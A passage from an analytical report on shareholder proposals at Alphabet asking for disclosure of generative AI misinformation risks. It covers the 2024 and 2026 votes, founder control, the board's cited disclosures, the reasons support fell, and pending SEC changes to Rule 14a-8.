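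The investors who announced their support in advance were much smaller. PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* lists six, including Rothschild & Co Asset Management, VidaCaixa and EdenTree, and none was among Alphabet's twenty largest shareholders in Glass Lewis's 2025 list. Only two gave reasons. Whitley Asset Management said information about exposure to misinformation "could be decision-useful for shareholders". EdenTree said the proposal would codify the oversight of AI that the board's audit committee already performed, but Proposal 12 contains no such provision. PRI lists almost the same explanation from EdenTree under Proposal 11, where it makes sense, so somebody probably copied it to the wrong place.

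### The case for and against founder control

In its reply to the equal-voting proposal, Alphabet's board argued that the company's share structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets management take calculated risks that pay off over many years. The board also cited exceptional returns over the company's life.

Alphabet's high returns give little sign that founder control benefited shareholders. Glass Lewis's figures show that Alphabet's shareholders earned an average of 23.2% a year over the five years to the end of 2024, compared with 14.5% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. But Alphabet was in a very profitable industry, and the average for its industry peers was 22.9%. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, because the peers probably include Meta, which also has a controlling founder.

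The argument about short-term pressure is better and has some bearing on AI. If investors fear that Google is falling behind, founders who can't lose a vote can more easily delay a chatbot that isn't ready. But the argument is a poor reason to reject Proposal 12, which asked for information about risks and put no pressure on Alphabet to raise profits quickly. Outside shareholders also can't make the founders use their freedom cautiously.

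NorthStar objected that Page and Brin keep control with less than 12% of the stock, though they no longer run the company. EdenTree, in its statement on PRI's *Equal shareholder voting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, accepted that the founders once had reason to want protection, but argued that after 20 years the benefits had "long since expired". It also complained that Alphabet had failed to act on proposals that most unaffiliated shareholders supported. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American investor group, recommends phasing out unequal voting rights within seven years. Google's would have ended in 2011 if the seven years were counted from its flotation.

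The board replied that shareholders are also protected by an independent chair, a majority of independent directors, annual elections and, since 2021, a rule that directors need a majority to be elected. These provide some oversight, but the founders have enough votes to elect every director without any other shareholder's support. John Hennessy, the independent chair, was re-elected in 2024 with 83% of the votes cast. If the directors and executive officers all voted for him, he received about 56% of the remaining votes.

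Proposals for equal voting fail for the same reason. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* notes that most independent shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta have voted for one vote per share, but that the existing share structure defeated the proposals. Page and Brin could give up control without any proposal by converting their Class B shares to Class A. If all the other Class B holders did the same, the two founders would have about 11% of the votes.

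## What Alphabet and its shareholders did after the vote

Alphabet doesn't appear to have published the report that Proposal 12 requested. The best evidence is the board's reply to a related proposal in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which lists the company's disclosures on AI and misinformation at length. None is a yearly assessment of the kind the filers wanted, and the board would surely have cited one if Alphabet had produced it.

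### What Alphabet has published

The table sorts the disclosures the board cited in 2026 according to the three parts of Proposal 12: risks, remedies and measured effect. The sorting is based on the board's descriptions and, for the two EU documents, on what the European rules require.

| Disclosure | Risks | Remedies | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible AI Progress Report, February 2026 | How Google looks for AI risks in general | How Google manages them | Number of test exercises |
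| Model cards | Each model's function and intended use | None described | None described |
| FACTS Leaderboard | None described | None described | Accuracy scores for AI models |
| EU risk assessment | Harm to elections, public debate and health | Steps to reduce it | Outside audit of legal compliance |
| EU disinformation report | Little | Policies and actions | Mostly counts of activity |

The progress report's main figure is that an internal team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad behaviour from Google's models. The board didn't say how often the team succeeded or how many exercises concerned false information.

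The FACTS Leaderboard comes closest to the third part of the request. It is a set of accuracy tests that Google's own researchers maintain, with results online. But a model's score on these tests doesn't show whether a particular safeguard, such as a filter or a watermark, reduced how much false information reached the public.

The board also relied on Google's AI Principles, which are commitments and provide none of the three parts. Google revised them in 2025, replacing a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a general promise to develop AI responsibly, according to Nolan (2026) in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. The revision had little to do with misinformation, but the board told shareholders that the principles Google first published in 2018 "continue to guide" the company, without mentioning the change.

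In October 2025 the board reorganised its oversight of risk by creating a Risk and Compliance Committee for Alphabet's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Its three members are the independent directors who also make up the Audit Committee, and it met once that year. John Hennessy, the board's chair, mentioned generative AI when he explained the change, but the proxy statement doesn't list AI or misinformation among the committee's duties.

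There is no evidence that the vote on Proposal 12, sixteen months earlier, led to the committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a vendor of company data, links the committee to a different proposal, which asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. The timing counts against that link too, because the proposal's supporting statement, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*, discusses the October 2025 changes, so its filers wrote it after them.

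### Microsoft in 2024 and Alphabet in 2025

The filers first went back to Microsoft, where Open MIC, Arjuna Capital and Ekō refiled their proposal in July 2024. Microsoft had published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May. Open MIC acknowledged that the report revealed more about how Microsoft develops and releases generative AI, but said it did not adequately meet key demands in the proposal.

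Microsoft's shareholders rejected the proposal in December 2024, according to the company's filing in CapEdge's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders*. GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business* reports that they had approved Arjuna's 2021 proposal on sexual harassment policies, which led to a report. A popular proposal can pass at Microsoft because no founder has a controlling vote.

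Another AI proposal at the 2024 Microsoft meeting, on the sourcing of data for AI, received 36.19% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*. Its formal request took its structure and much of its wording from the misinformation proposal, but addressed the risk of improperly using other people's data. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, brought a similar proposal to Alphabet in 2025 and again in 2026.

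No misinformation proposal seems to have been on Alphabet's 2025 ballot. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports three defeated AI proposals, none of them from the 2024 filers. The 2024 proposal's 17.6% support was well above the 5% that the SEC requires for resubmission after one vote, so the rules didn't keep it off the ballot. The filers don't appear to have explained why they didn't return. They may have concentrated on Microsoft, or filed at Alphabet and withdrawn, but there is no sign of an agreement with the company.

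One proposal on the 2025 ballot attacked the idea behind Proposal 12. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* argues that AI companies use vague misinformation policies to censor discussion of subjects such as COVID-19 and abortion, and cites the 2024 request as an example of the demand for more censorship.

### The 2026 proposal

A misinformation proposal was on Alphabet's ballot again in 2026, this time filed by Vancity Investment Management of Vancouver. Open MIC supported the filing and announced it that February in *AI and Misinformation* (2026). Vancity asked the board to commission a third-party assessment rather than write a yearly report. The assessment would cover what more Alphabet could do about "the proliferation of false information on the platform", and shareholders would receive a summary. The board could choose to include new uses of human reviewers, algorithms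 or whistleblowers to find and remove falsehoods sooner.

Vancity thus focused on remedies and no longer asked for a regular measure of whether they worked. It also left AI out of the formal request, although the title and supporting statement are about AI. Read literally, the request covers any false information on "the platform", which Vancity didn't define.

In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, had invented serious criminal allegations against her. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", the model had produced links to fabricated news articles. Blackburn told Google to "shut it down until you can control it", and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. People who had already downloaded Gemma could still use their copies. The error was possibly defamatory, and it was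 also politically awkward because Blackburn chairs a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection and technology.

Some of the other evidence was weaker than it looked. The proposal cited NewsGuard's finding that Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. Open MIC's announcement attributed that figure to Google's search summaries, but the figure came from an audit of chatbots. The audit's headline rate was 35%, about twice Gemini's. NewsGuard had also found that Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, advanced false claims every time a tester prompted it to. That finding is relevant to deliberate disinformation but doesn't show how often the tool misleads ordinary users.

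The filers also listed lawsuits in Delaware, Washington, Minnesota and Brazil over AI falsehoods. Their Washington example in the proposal was a suit by the publisher Penske over Google's use of its journalism. In a later letter to shareholders, they replaced it with an article about Robby Starbuck's suit, which they had already counted under Delaware. The Brazilian case was stronger evidence of legal risk because, according to the headline of the article they cited, a court there had ordered Google to pay damages.

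The board recommended voting against the proposal, though it admitted again that language models make errors. It argued that Alphabet's policies, testing and disclosures made an outside assessment unnecessary. It also cited newer measures, including the FACTS tests and SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated material.

In their reply, Vancity Investment Management and Open MIC's *Preventing Material Risks from AI-generated Misinformation* (2026), the filers fairly criticized the board for naming the FACTS Leaderboard without giving Gemini's result. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model in April 2026, but it was only 69%. The filers then tried to confirm this figure by asking Gemini how often it was wrong, and it gave 31.2%. That is just 100% minus a score of 68.8%, so it doesn't independently confirm the score. It also isn't the error rate in everyday use, because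 the leaderboard's questions were chosen to test models.

The filers cited research in which publicly available tools defeated leading watermarking techniques, including SynthID, between 57% and 100% of the time. They also cited a Guardian investigation that found advice in Google's AI Overviews for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of the right advice.

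The filers and the board also disagreed about whether Alphabet already had outside scrutiny. Google had set up an external advisory council on AI in 2019 and abandoned it after criticism from employees and the public. The filers argued that no formal outside body had audited the company's AI decisions since. The board pointed to the company's work with independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, but didn't say what they had tested. Apollo is best known for studying whether AI models deceive their developers, not whether chatbots get their facts right, so the board's answer left much of the filers' objection unaddressed.

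Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) voted for the proposal. It gave the same standard explanation as for its 2023 vote at Microsoft, but it didn't apply that explanation to every AI proposal. It opposed the proposals on data use and on the Audit Committee's charter because it saw no significant gaps in Alphabet's management or reporting. Its vote for this proposal therefore suggests that it found Alphabet's disclosures on misinformation lacking.

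### Why support fell

The proposal received about 1.15 billion votes in favour and 11.18 billion against. PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* records 9.30% support, just over half the 2024 figure of 17.6%.

Alphabet's directors and executive officers had 7,705,997,766 votes in 2026. If they all voted against the proposal, support among the other shareholders was 24.8%, down from 45.7% in 2024 by the same method. If all Class B votes are excluded instead, support fell from 56.3% to 28.9%. Changes in the insiders' holdings therefore don't explain the fall.

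Some investors may have disliked the new request because it went beyond a report on risks, which only provides information. Vancity wanted an assessment of how to "eliminate false information", which could sound like a demand to remove more content. Investors are less likely to have objected to the use of a third party. In 2024 the proposal for an independent assessment of Google's targeted advertising did slightly better than Proposal 12, and NBIM supported Vancity's proposal even though it opposes proposals that prescribe detailed methods.

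The National Legal and Policy Center's proposal on data use kept the structure of the 2024 misinformation request, so its result is a rough test of the old wording. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, it received 12.2% of the vote, or about 33% excluding directors' and officers' votes. Holders of at least 365 million votes therefore supported that proposal but not Vancity's. The two proposals had different subjects and filers, but the comparison suggests that the old wording might have won Vancity more support, though not as much as in 2024.

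A general decline in support for social proposals probably matters more. Average support for environmental and social proposals at the 1,500 companies in a broad American index fell for the fourth year in a row in 2025, to 14%, according to Ernst & Young figures reported by ESG Dive. At Alphabet in 2026, a proposal on customer data and government use of its technology received only 6.0%, although NBIM and a coalition of more than 40 investors backed it. A proposal for equal voting rights received 31.1%, almost the same as in 2024, which suggests that investors had not simply become more willing to follow the board.

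ISS, whose recommendations carry weight with many investors, had backed Proposal 12. If it opposed Vancity's proposal, that might also explain much of the fall. The filers' 2026 letter doesn't mention support from any proxy adviser, but it may have been written before ISS made its recommendation, which in 2024 came only two weeks before the meeting. Only three investors declared their support in advance on PRI's page, half as many as in 2024. One of them, Anima, argued that an outside assessment would help shareholders judge whether Alphabet's current measures work.

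### Whether a third proposal could reach the ballot

The 2026 result may keep the subject off Alphabet's ballot for several years. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as earlier ones if support in the latest vote was below a threshold. That threshold rises from 5% to 25% depending on how many times shareholders voted on the subject in the previous five calendar years. The company can exclude the proposal on this ground only if the latest vote was in the previous three calendar years.

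If the 2024 and 2026 proposals count as the same subject, there have been two votes and the threshold is 15%. Vancity's 9.3% falls short of that, so Alphabet could exclude a third proposal from its meetings in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If they count as different subjects, Vancity's proposal needed only 5% on its first vote, so it could return in 2027.

Alphabet would have the better argument. The rule covers proposals on the same subject matter even if their requests differ, and both proposals were about false information from Google's generative AI. The filers could reply that one sought a report on risks and the other an outside review of remedies, or that Vancity's formal request wasn't limited to AI. But those differences seem too small to make the subjects different.

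Until recently, SEC staff would probably have been the first to address such a dispute. In November 2025 they announced that they would stop giving substantive responses to most requests to exclude proposals during the 2025–2026 season. Baker Botts' *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* says they cited limited resources and existing guidance. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the filer if they planned to exclude a proposal. Alphabet could have tried to exclude Vancity's proposal this way, but it included the proposal in its proxy statement.

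The staff announced in August 2026 that they would withdraw from their traditional role in the process, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Alphabet would now have to decide for itself whether a third proposal covered the same subject, and the filers' main remedy would be to sue. Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform* counts six lawsuits over excluded proposals in the past season, a small share of all exclusions.

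The SEC has also made it harder for small investors to campaign. In January 2026 its staff said they would object to voluntary notices of exempt solicitation, the filings that Arjuna and Open MIC used in 2024. In September the SEC proposed ending these notices altogether. Investors could still publish their letters elsewhere, but other shareholders would no longer find them among the company's SEC filings.

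The SEC's plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 would make the resubmission thresholds irrelevant. A shareholder might still present a proposal at the meeting even if it wasn't on Alphabet's voting card. Under a related change, Alphabet could then vote against the proposal on behalf of shareholders who had returned its card, unless they had ticked a box to prevent this. Alphabet would have to describe the proposal briefly and disclose how it intended to vote.

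The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and intrudes on state law. It estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but McRitchie objects that the agency put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts expect a lawsuit could pause the change.

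The current rule remains in force for now, and proposals for Alphabet's 2027 proxy statement are due by 25 December 2026. As of early December, nobody appears to have announced a new misinformation proposal. Filing before the deadline might not secure a vote, because the SEC could adopt its final rule before the meeting. McRitchie wants Congress to press for the current rule to cover proposals that shareholders have already submitted.
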